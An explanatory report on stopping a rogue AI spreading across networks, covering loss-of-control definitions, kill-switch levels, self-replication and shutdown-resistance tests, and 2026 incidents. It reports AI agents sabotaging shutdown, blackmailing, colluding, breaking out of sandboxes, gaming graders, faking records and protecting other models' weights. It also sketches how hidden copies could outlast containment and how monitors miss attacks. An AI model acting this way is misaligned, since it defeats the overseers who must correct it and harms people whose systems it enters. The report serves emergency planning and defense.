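# How a rogue AI spreading across networks could be stopped, and why that takes more than one state

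## What it means to stop a spreading AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that operates outside anyone's control and that people could bring back under control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The worry is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over a hundred experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. In one form of the worry, a system copies itself from machine to machine across the internet, so that switching off any one machine leaves the rest running. Proposals for stopping such a system range from revoking its passwords or shutting down a data center to cutting countries off from the internet or disabling electronics across a whole region with an electromagnetic pulse. A government that orders any of these steps can reach mainly the machines on its own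 territory, so stopping a spreading AI depends on politics between states as much as on engineering.

### What spreads, and what it needs

A spreading AI is first of all a file containing the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training until the model gives useful answers. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far fewer. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, about what a laptop's disk holds. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the fast memory of AI chips. A data-center chip has roughly 100 to 300 gigabytes of this memory, so four to ten chips are enough, which means one or two servers. Small models run on a single gaming computer.

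Anyone with the weights file and enough compute can run the model, because ordinary weights contain nothing that ties them to the developer's site. Copying the file leaves the original intact, and each running instance (a "copy") works whether or not the others do.

A model does nothing by itself, though. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how people can halt AI systems, the law professor Perez (2026) separates the model from the program around it. A model asked to send an email only produces a request in text; the program that holds the email account does the sending. Developers call a model with such a program around it an agent. To spread, an agent has to take its program as well as its weights, and both need machines, electricity, a network connection, and credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services. It also needs money or stolen access. Cloud companies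 rent out machines, but they want payment and often proof of identity. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models could not yet reliably pass such identity checks, but that finding is now ten months old and may be out of date.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centers, networks, power, factories and robots among the things an AI would need to function at global scale, since people or machines would have to replace broken hardware. Some of these may be enough for an AI to survive in one place.

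### Two definitions of loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, defines loss of control as a situation where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Bengio and colleagues instead define it as a situation where at least one general-purpose AI system runs outside anyone's control and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

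RAND's definition depends on a failure and its consequences, while the definition from Bengio and colleagues depends on how hard the failure is to reverse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Oversight had plainly failed, but Hugging Face's defenders stopped the intrusion. RAND's definition could cover this episode, but the definition from Bengio and colleagues does not.

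The stricter test is hard to apply in practice because it depends on the cost of recovery, which nobody knows in the first hours of an emergency. Planners can apply RAND's wording at once, but it is too broad to help them decide when to take drastic measures, and Somani and colleagues themselves note that there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a third wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which doesn't require an estimate of cost. It also covers passive loss of control, where people gradually hand over decisions until they cannot take them back. Bengio and colleagues set that form aside in their chapter on loss of control, and emergency shutdowns would do little against it because there is no runaway copy to shut down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026)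 criticizes writers on the topic for often failing to ask first what control is.

The stricter sense is more useful here, because nobody would cut a country off from the internet over an incident that one security team could end in an afternoon. Gruetzemacher also adopts it and distinguishes its two cases. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a response plan. If it would be impossible, only work done beforehand can help, such as hardening infrastructure so that an AI cannot seize it.

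### Containment and eradication

Computer-security teams have long treated containment and eradication as separate steps in dealing with an intruder. Gruetzemacher applies the distinction to rogue AI, calling the second step "threat neutralization". Containment stops the AI from spreading and acting freely, but copies may survive, dormant on a disk or running on a disconnected machine. Eradication removes every copy.

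The difference matters because containment works only while people maintain it. If they reconnect the networks while copies survive, the AI can spread again, which Gruetzemacher describes as resetting the clock. Destroying most of the copies first only delays their regrowth, and preventing it requires destroying all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that copies double every day when nothing hinders them, and that defenders destroy 99 percent of them before lifting containment. The copies would return to their old number in under a week. If defenders destroyed all but one copy in a million, it would take about twenty days. In general, the delay is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(1/*s*), where *s* is the surviving fraction, so in this example defenders must halve the survivors again for each extra day.

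Nobody knows the real doubling time. Defenders would use the pause to repair the weaknesses that let the AI in, but the AI may have prepared for it too. Gruetzemacher sketches a system that hides its weights in pieces on consumer devices before containment begins. A small program watches for signs that the emergency is ending, then restarts the model, which now has the experience of one failed attempt. The sketch is hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher concedes that such a copy might run very slowly. But from outside, defenders could not tell a network full of dormant copies from a clean one.

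An outbreak would be easier to stop if it came from many ordinary AI systems interacting badly, with none working against its operators. Switching off whatever let them coordinate might then be enough. Against an AI that resists, one sure method is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but keeping networks down. Replacing the affected networks and computers entirely would be almost as certain to work. Gruetzemacher doubts that any society would choose such a course unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival. The most extreme containment would itself be a disaster, because a widespread power shutdown would disrupt hospitals, food and water for billions of people. Pressure to restore power would grow daily, well before anyone could show that the AI had been eradicated.

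### Three situations

How hard it is to stop a spreading AI depends mostly on where its copies are. In situation (a), every copy runs on machines owned by one operator who is willing to stop it. In situation (b), copies run at several sites with different owners, and defenders can identify the sites. In situation (c), copies run on many machines in many countries, and nobody has a full list of them.

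When a single willing operator controls the AI, shutting it down is easy. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a local cutoff is probably trivial in technical terms, saying "You literally unplug a cable." It is harder to notice the problem in time and to be willing to act. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI now has an AI monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within thirty minutes. But monitors can miss attacks. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its own monitor ten times on each of forty simulated attacks, the monitor never caught half of them and caught only eight every time. Vermeer also thinks companies have an incentive not to use a kill switch, even where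 building one is trivial, because shutting down a system loses them money and ground to competitors. If the operator refuses, the case no longer falls under situation (a), even if a shutdown would be technically easy.

When a rogue AI runs on machines with several owners, stopping it takes coordination. Perez points out that an agent's program and its model ordinarily run on different firms' servers, and stopping either leaves the other running. If copies sit at five sites with different owners and only four owners act, the copy at the fifth can reinfect the rest. Somebody has to find each owner, convince or compel them, and get them to act at about the same time. Gruetzemacher suspects that situation (b), in which an AI has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable machines, would not last long, because an AI that has got beyond a single data center has probably got well beyond it.

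Situation (c) follows that window, and Vermeer calls a global cutoff at that point "an almost impossible thing to do". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this is because an off switch works only on infrastructure people know about, and fails once the AI's activity extends beyond it. This could happen even with unsophisticated AI. One of Gruetzemacher's scenarios is a swarm of agents of modest ability, spread over cloud servers and household devices, that together are very hard to remove.

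The situation defenders face depends largely on when they detect the AI. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices it. They also highlight the risk from models whose weights are free to download, because people can run and alter them with little oversight. Copies of such models are already stored on a great many disks. People operate those copies, so their existence is not an emergency, but if an agent built on one of these models went rogue, eradication in the strict sense would be impossible from the first day.

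### Where defenders can cut an AI off

In *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out that people can build a kill switch at many levels, from the power supply up to the software. Each level has an owner who has the technical means to shut the AI down, and that owner is not necessarily the company that made it. The table follows this approach and takes most of its owners and gaps from Perez.

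| Level | What a cut does | Who controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and credentials | Revokes accounts, passwords and keys | The firm using the agent; the services it connects to | The program may find another tool or route |
| Model | Stops the model from producing output | The company running the model | Instructions already issued; copies of the weights elsewhere |
| Facility | Shuts down servers or a whole data center | The cloud or data-center operator | The program can start again at another site |
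| Chip | Makes the processor refuse to work without permission | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips without such a mechanism |
| Network | Blocks one address or many connections | Internet providers and other network operators | Copies keep running on both sides of the cut |
| Power | Cuts the electricity | The utility or the data center | Sites with their own supply; actions already completed |

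Some of these switches are already on sale. Axios describes a product from the software firm MuleSoft that blocks an agent's credentials and lets its operator halt anything from a single request to a company's entire account. Versions of the technology also exist at the chip level, but they would need hardening against serious attempts to bypass them.

Each level also allows narrow and broad cuts. In physical infrastructure, for example, defenders can disconnect one chip or a whole data center. Feldgoise and colleagues stress that broader cuts affect more bystanders. They recommend that whoever orders a shutdown first establish where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who owns that measure, and how to check that it worked. Defenders can answer all four questions quickly in situation (a), but in situation (c) they can't quickly locate the source.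 They therefore lose the narrow options and must cut networks and power, which belong to telecom firms and utilities that may never have dealt with an AI company.

### What evidence there is

What is known about stopping a spreading AI comes from many kinds of sources. Researchers have built spreading AI on purpose, and *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes one example, a cheap worm that moves between devices without human guidance. Companies have published accounts of agents that escaped their test environments. Engineers have estimated what it would take to shut down data centers, chips and networks, and those estimates can be checked against real outages and government-ordered disconnections. Officials and experts have played through imagined crises. Other sources include statutes, some theory about how states behave when only a few of them act, and the record of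 joint emergency action in other fields.

As of early December 2026, nobody has had to stop an AI in situation (c), running on many unknown machines in many countries. In October, Sourbut (2026) sorted the year's incidents in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* and found that AI systems had broken into other people's computers and out of their own confinement, while full escape remained hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". In mid-November, IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reported a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that rogue agents could take over the internet.

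The nearest thing to an exception is an agent that Fadilpašić (2026) reported in October in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. It searches the internet for exposed language models, hijacks them and recruits other agents into a cryptocurrency-mining operation. This is AI activity spreading across strangers' machines, but it looks like crime carried out for people who profit from it, and it is not obviously "outside anyone's control".

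Opinions differ on how reassuring the gap is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the record, found weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, and called for continued monitoring of the abilities that could lead to them. Perez, citing the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is warier of treating a quiet record as evidence of safety, because a more capable system can better predict which actions its overseers would catch and may limit itself to those they would miss.

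## Experiments and incidents: what AI systems have done so far

Well before agents broke out of any company's test environment, researchers were testing whether AI systems could copy themselves. In an experiment, researchers can order a model to do things its developer would never want, whereas incidents show what agents do without being asked.

### Tests of self-copying

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. RepliBench divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on another machine, and keeping that copy running. The researchers wrote twenty families of tasks, with simulated versions of some real services, and gave them to five leading models of the time. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than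 half the time in fifteen families, but in only nine when the researchers used the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud machines and copy weights out of lightly guarded storage, but they did badly at identity checks and at setting up copies that would last.

Scores on separate abilities are hard to turn into a forecast. An escaping system needs all of the abilities in a row, so its chances at each stage must be multiplied together. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four stages, it would get through all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 75 percent (1 − 0.87¹⁰). Real attempts would not be independent, because a failed one may alert somebody, whereas failure in a test environment has no consequences for the model.

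Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in a study cited by *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, reported a more alarming result. Eleven of the 32 AI systems they tested could set up a working copy of themselves without human help, and some of the eleven were small enough to run on a personal computer. The two studies are compatible because AISI's task included getting the money, the machine and the weights. The systems that Pan and colleagues tested started with their own weights and a machine to work on, so they didn't have to steal anything or get past anyone.

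Newer tests come closer to what defenders worry about. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, describes a test that combined hacking with copying in a chain of replications across machines in different places. The researchers concluded that even people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents, and that each new generation of models brings the ability closer to cheap, common hardware, where containment would be much harder. They were more cautious about the strongest models. If one went rogue, it would first have to steal or rebuild its own weights and might then need specialized machines to run on. The systems that could spread most easily today are therefore probably not the most capable ones.

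*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 risk report, defines success strictly. An agent must move its weights, its program and the software they depend on to other machines and get everything working there without human supervision. In one scenario, the agent has to keep a service running under changing load, so copying itself is a sensible way to do the job. In a newer one, an automated process keeps shutting services down to reclaim computing power, and the evaluators watch whether the agent replicates in response. That process is a weak defense because it does not search for copies or work out where the last one went, and it cannot contact the owner of the next machine.

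*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a June paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, still put fully autonomous replication beyond current agents, but the evidence it cited was AISI's work from 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, made a broader assessment in February and March 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against active efforts to shut them down.

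METR's second conclusion matters most for emergency planning, but the experiments on copying provide little evidence about it. In those tests, no security team hunts the copies, and no cloud company closes an account paid for with a stolen card. The tests can therefore show that a model is able to copy itself, but not how long the copies would survive or how quickly their number would double, which any containment plan depends on. They also can't show whether the model would try to copy itself without being told to.

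### Tests of resistance to shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Schlatter and colleagues, describes the best-known test of this kind. The researchers gave thirteen models simple problems to solve and warned them partway through that the machine was about to shut down. The models could disable the shutdown program, and over more than 100,000 trials, several sometimes did so to finish the task. One sabotaged the program in up to 97 percent of trials despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The rates varied greatly between models and depended on the instruction's wording and its position in the prompt. This instability makes it hard to read the results as a settled wish to survive, but it also makes the models' behavior hard for operators to rely on.

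In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. The emails revealed that an executive who planned to shut the model down that day was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and models from other companies often did the same. Anthropic has since traced the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, and says it has removed the behavior from newer models. Anthropic may well have removed the blackmail, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) then described four other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Training a model to avoid known failures is less help against those that nobody has tested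 for yet.

Models have also protected each other. *Signals in the Noise* cites work by Potter and colleagues (2026) in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to save it from deletion.

In all these tests the agent could interfere with the switch or with the person about to use it. The results are therefore evidence mainly about controls that are on the same machine as the agent or depend on its cooperation. They are much weaker evidence about cutting off an agent at the data center or the power supply, because the agent would have to reach those controls before it could interfere with them.

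### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them without its usual cyber safeguards, on isolated machines that should have had no route to the internet. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account, and OpenAI published its own technical report.

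OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each on its own task and in theory unable to contact the others. Some of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI identified 198 of the test's 898 tasks that no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among them. On July 8, stuck agents began leaving notes on an internal server that supplied software packages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. One became a coordinator and sent out about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active.

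The agents spent most of their effort trying to trick the automatic scorer. They could already get the right answers illegitimately, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, and they hoped data on Hugging Face would reveal how the check worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check. About 700 agents joined the attack. Their reasoning logs show that they recognized it as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

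Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of Saturday, July 11. In under thirteen hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. Fortune (2026) reported, based on Hugging Face's timeline, that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. But the agents could replace failed attempts faster than human attackers can.

The attack then weakened, partly by accident. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, and by that morning the runs of every central coordinator that METR identified had also ended. METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut the remaining agents off from its systems on July 13, about two days after the first commands ran on its servers and five days after the agents first got out to the internet. It also revoked and replaced the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law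 enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

OpenAI played no part in ending the attack. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached its data.

### The warnings OpenAI had, and the events of July 19

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents overloaded the package server until it failed. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within hours.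 Cyber tests resumed on July 7. Shortly after midnight on July 8, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

Gruetzemacher warns against lifting containment too early because copies may survive in hiding. OpenAI's experience in July suggests that the problem can return even if no copy survives. The new agents ran on the same model, and much of the problem came back. That model had trained while the improvised message board and the route to the internet were open, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behavior.

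On July 19, agents from another unreleased model found keys and tools that earlier agents had stored on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. They then took control of a cluster on OpenAI's cloud service and created connections that could have exposed part of the company's internal systems to the public internet. In a separate run that day, agents broke out of their container, took full control of the machine it ran on and moved through connected systems. Unusual activity that day set off the alarm that finally led OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face attack.

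This time responders moved fast, stopping the ExploitGym runs in progress soon after they began investigating. In the first hours of July 20 they shut down six programs that the agents had launched, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, Hugging Face recognized two that it had already replaced, and the firms realized they were probably investigating the same incident. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away the weights. On July 25 it halted the main model's remaining training and use, along with its derivatives. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. A willing operator searching its own computers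 had taken ten days from the alarm to find the last running version, though nothing suggests that this version was hiding.

METR's investigation stopped at July 13 and excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI is the only source for the events of July 19. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined, in which agents had faked the record of a command, though only in small trials. But OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different logs. If METR's finding extends to the logs that monitors read, a future investigator could not assume that an agent's own record was accurate.

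### Incidents at Anthropic

In late July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August it found a fourth, from January. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

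The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. CyberScoop reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed the signs but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped. Two of the three organizations in the first disclosure had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them. This is probably the year's most worrying detail for anyone hoping to catch a spreading AI early, because victims can't warn others about an intrusion they haven't noticed.

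On August 4, AISI reported an incident of its own. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers milder behavior. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In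 the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The website's filter marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

### How these cases compare with the emergency that planners fear

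All of these incidents belong to situation (a), in which every copy runs on machines whose operator is willing to stop it. None of the companies reported losing control of a model's weights.

| Incident | Where the model and its tools ran | Did it cross a border? | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Models at OpenAI; attack tools also on other firms' machines | Both firms have US headquarters, but some servers may have been abroad | Received a report; none had to act to end it |
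| OpenAI's own systems, July 19 | OpenAI | No sign of it | None had to act |
| Four intrusions in Anthropic's cyber tests | Under test by an outside partner | None reported | None had to act |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | Under test by AISI | British tester, American model | AISI, itself a government body, ran the test and reported the incident |
| Claude on real websites | Anthropic's evaluations and internal use | Known cases involved US agencies | The White House received a briefing and told AI firms to secure their systems |

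The Hugging Face case had one feature of situation (b). The models ran at OpenAI, but the agents had placed programs on Hugging Face's servers and in a customer's account at Modal, a cloud company, and stored files in an account on another service. One program on Hugging Face's servers checked for new instructions every five seconds. If OpenAI had switched off its models, that program would have kept checking but received nothing. Hugging Face could remove the programs and block access, but it could not stop the models, which kept running at OpenAI for days after July 13. Each company controlled only part of the attack, and until July 20 neither knew that the other controlled the rest. Both were reachable and willing to cooperate. If one of them had been in a hostile country or had not answered its email, the attack might have resumed with new credentials.

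No incident so far shows how hard it would be to stop a system that is trying to survive, because these agents were trying to pass a test. METR found that they faked records to fool the automatic scorer, but saw no case in which they reasoned about fooling humans. No one has reported that they tried to move their weights out of OpenAI, and they stopped when their runs ended.

The record is also biased because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Anthropic found its four by searching old logs, one of them about seven months late. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them. That would make the record fuller, but it would still depend on logs that companies keep of agents they know they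 are running. A copy that had escaped to somebody else's machine would not appear in those logs.

### Emergency procedures since July

OpenAI's main change is the thirty-minute rule described earlier, which makes pausing the default. It addresses the failure of June 27, when people correctly investigated an alarm but let the test continue. The company now says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning the attack's signs. A monitor also helps only if people act on its alerts, so the pausing rule may matter more.

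OpenAI is also building a tool to halt tests across the company by type of test or agent, and a system that would end a test automatically if the people on call do not respond. Its new protocol will define which behaviors require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may decide to pause activity, isolate systems or allow a restart. OpenAI had some of these powers in July, but early signs of trouble had not reached the leaders responsible for using them. The plan lists notifying outsiders among the decisions someone must be responsible for.

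Hugging Face has changed its alerting so that serious warnings reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week. AISI no longer gives its cyber tests internet access by default. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations in July when it began reviewing transcripts, and in October it cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It is also changing its training to make further misbehavior less likely.

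Governments became involved late and mainly received information. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a White House directive, issued after Anthropic's disclosure, telling AI firms to secure their systems. Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip on October 7, eighty-one days after Claude sent it.

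## Engineering studies: shutting down data centers and their power

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could all switch off the models involved in the incidents of 2026 once they had noticed the problem. Engineering studies cover cases where no operator can switch off the model, or where the operator that can do so refuses. The most detailed study for the United States is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. It arranges the possible responses as a ladder of six steps. The last step, cutting a data center off from the electricity grid, is the costliest and the least precise.

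### The six steps

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, revoking credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI holds keys or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Stopping the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
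| 4. Stopping the facility | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, does not answer, or has lost its own systems to the AI |
| 5. Forced network disconnection | The companies that carry the site's traffic, internet exchange points, the building's operator | Defenders miss one connection |
| 6. Grid disconnection | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI has machines abroad |

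Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading company's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data center, a building where many customers keep their machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts collecting payments disguised as consulting fees. Monitoring misses the attacks because the agent gives the firm false logs. Revoking credentials fails because the agent has created new ones under the firm's verified account, and nobody has a full list. The developer cannot stop the model either, because the license covers what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the machines.

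A milder form of the second failure happened on July 19, when agents got back into OpenAI's systems with keys that earlier agents had stored. But OpenAI owned the machines, so it could still go to step 3. In the hypothetical case, the next person able to act is the building's operator, who may know nothing about what a customer's machines are computing.

The first steps to stop a rogue AI can fail because the developer refuses to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people don't agree in time that the AI is out of control. If these four failures were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, all four would occur together once in ten thousand cases. But a capable AI could deliberately cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so the chance that they occur together is at least the chance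 that the AI can and does do this, which may be far higher. More safeguards of the same kind would help little against such an AI. Cutting the power is attractive because the power supply seems to lie outside the AI's reach.

Even so, Colgan and colleagues call the grid "at best a weak backstop". They see a court order to the operator as the realistic route if companies refuse to act, and that takes time. The legal process could last long enough for an agent to copy itself, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Colgan and colleagues also limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. For a shutdown to work, detecting the AI, getting an order and carrying it out must together take less time than the AI needs to start a copy at another site. The copying alone can be quick, since a terabyte of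 weights takes about thirteen minutes to send at ten gigabits per second and a little over two hours at one gigabit. Detection took much longer in July, when at least eleven days passed between the agents reaching the internet and OpenAI discovering their attack on Hugging Face.

A power cut is therefore mainly useful against an AI that cannot move, perhaps because it has no money or machines elsewhere, or cannot reach its own weights. The invented case is worrying because the weights are already on the rented machines, so the agent would not have to steal them from the developer.

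### Why a data center keeps running without the grid

Large data centers usually take their power from high-voltage lines through a substation. To disconnect a data center, the utility opens circuit breakers, which are switches built to interrupt very large currents. Grid power stops immediately, but the servers keep running.

According to *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, batteries take over from the grid at once. Some sites have large battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts, and others have small ones in each server rack. The batteries need to last only until diesel generators start. Another design uses a heavy spinning wheel, whose momentum drives a generator while a diesel engine comes up to speed.

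Colgan and colleagues list five problems that could undermine a shutdown order today, including backup power, the difficulty of locating the AI, and legal and institutional uncertainties. On backup power, they cite two recent events in which data centers kept running without the grid. Northern Virginia, which has the country's heaviest concentration of data centers, has had several such events.

On the evening of July 10, 2024, equipment failed on a transmission line there. The line's automatic controls repeatedly tried to restore it, causing six voltage dips within 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. Dozens of sites treated the dips as an outage, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Many had controls that count dips, switch to backup power after three in a minute, and stay on it until a person switches them back. About 1,500 megawatts of data center demand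 left the grid, and about 1,260 of those did not return for hours. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number of data centers involved at about 70.

The event of July 22, 2026, was larger. At 7:56 in the morning, a cable pulled loose from its fitting on another line in the same region. According to PJM, which runs the grid across much of the Mid-Atlantic, 2,970 megawatts of demand moved to backup power, and the resulting rise in voltage disconnected another 1,099. The net drop was about 3,800 megawatts, more than a fifth of demand in the local utility Dominion's zone. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes Dominion's preliminary finding that the customers returned to the grid within thirty minutes. Data centers can stay on backup power much longer, and did so for several days after a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer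 of 2025, according to *Data Centers and Outages* (Gottlieb), which cites Virginia's environment agency.

These events are good evidence that backup systems work at scale and without warning, but they did not test a forced shutdown. In 2024 and 2026 the data centers' own controls disconnected them, not the utilities, and their operators could reconnect whenever they chose. Nobody was blocking fuel deliveries or trying to stop the generators.

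A utility cannot easily tell a data center that has switched to its generators from one that has shut down, because demand on the grid falls either way. After these events, NERC's investigators had to ask the owners what had happened. If officials cut grid power to stop a rogue AI, they would need someone inside the building, or a trustworthy signal from it, to know whether the AI had stopped.

Some AI sites also make their own electricity. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, gas turbines supply power and batteries smooth out sudden swings in demand. A utility can do little to shut down a site that does not depend on it, but the gas supplier may have more leverage. On-site plants also have weaknesses. The turbines at Colossus had developed cracks, according to a person quoted in Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026).

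In 2026, US emergency orders pushed data centers toward backup power. A July order let PJM tell backup generators to run as a last resort in a shortage, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026). An October order allowed a distributor to move large customers onto their backup supplies, as Combs reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026). Both orders protect the grid while data centers keep computing, so using the same kind of order against a rogue AI would leave it running.

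Stopping the computing requires shutting down the servers or cutting the power between them and the backup supply. The site's operator normally controls both switches. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call shutting down AI systems confined to data centers relatively straightforward technically. They are probably right if the operator cooperates. Otherwise, authorities would have to enter the building or wait for the backup fuel to run out.

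### Finding the machines

All of this assumes that defenders know which building to shut down. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites that can run a leading model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that can train one. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights, so they need very fast links. A finished model's weights stay fixed, so each copy can run on its own.

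A model with a trillion weights, a size that the largest open-weight models had reached by 2025, fits on one server of eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. That leaves about half a terabyte for the text the model is working on, so the server can often run many agents at once.

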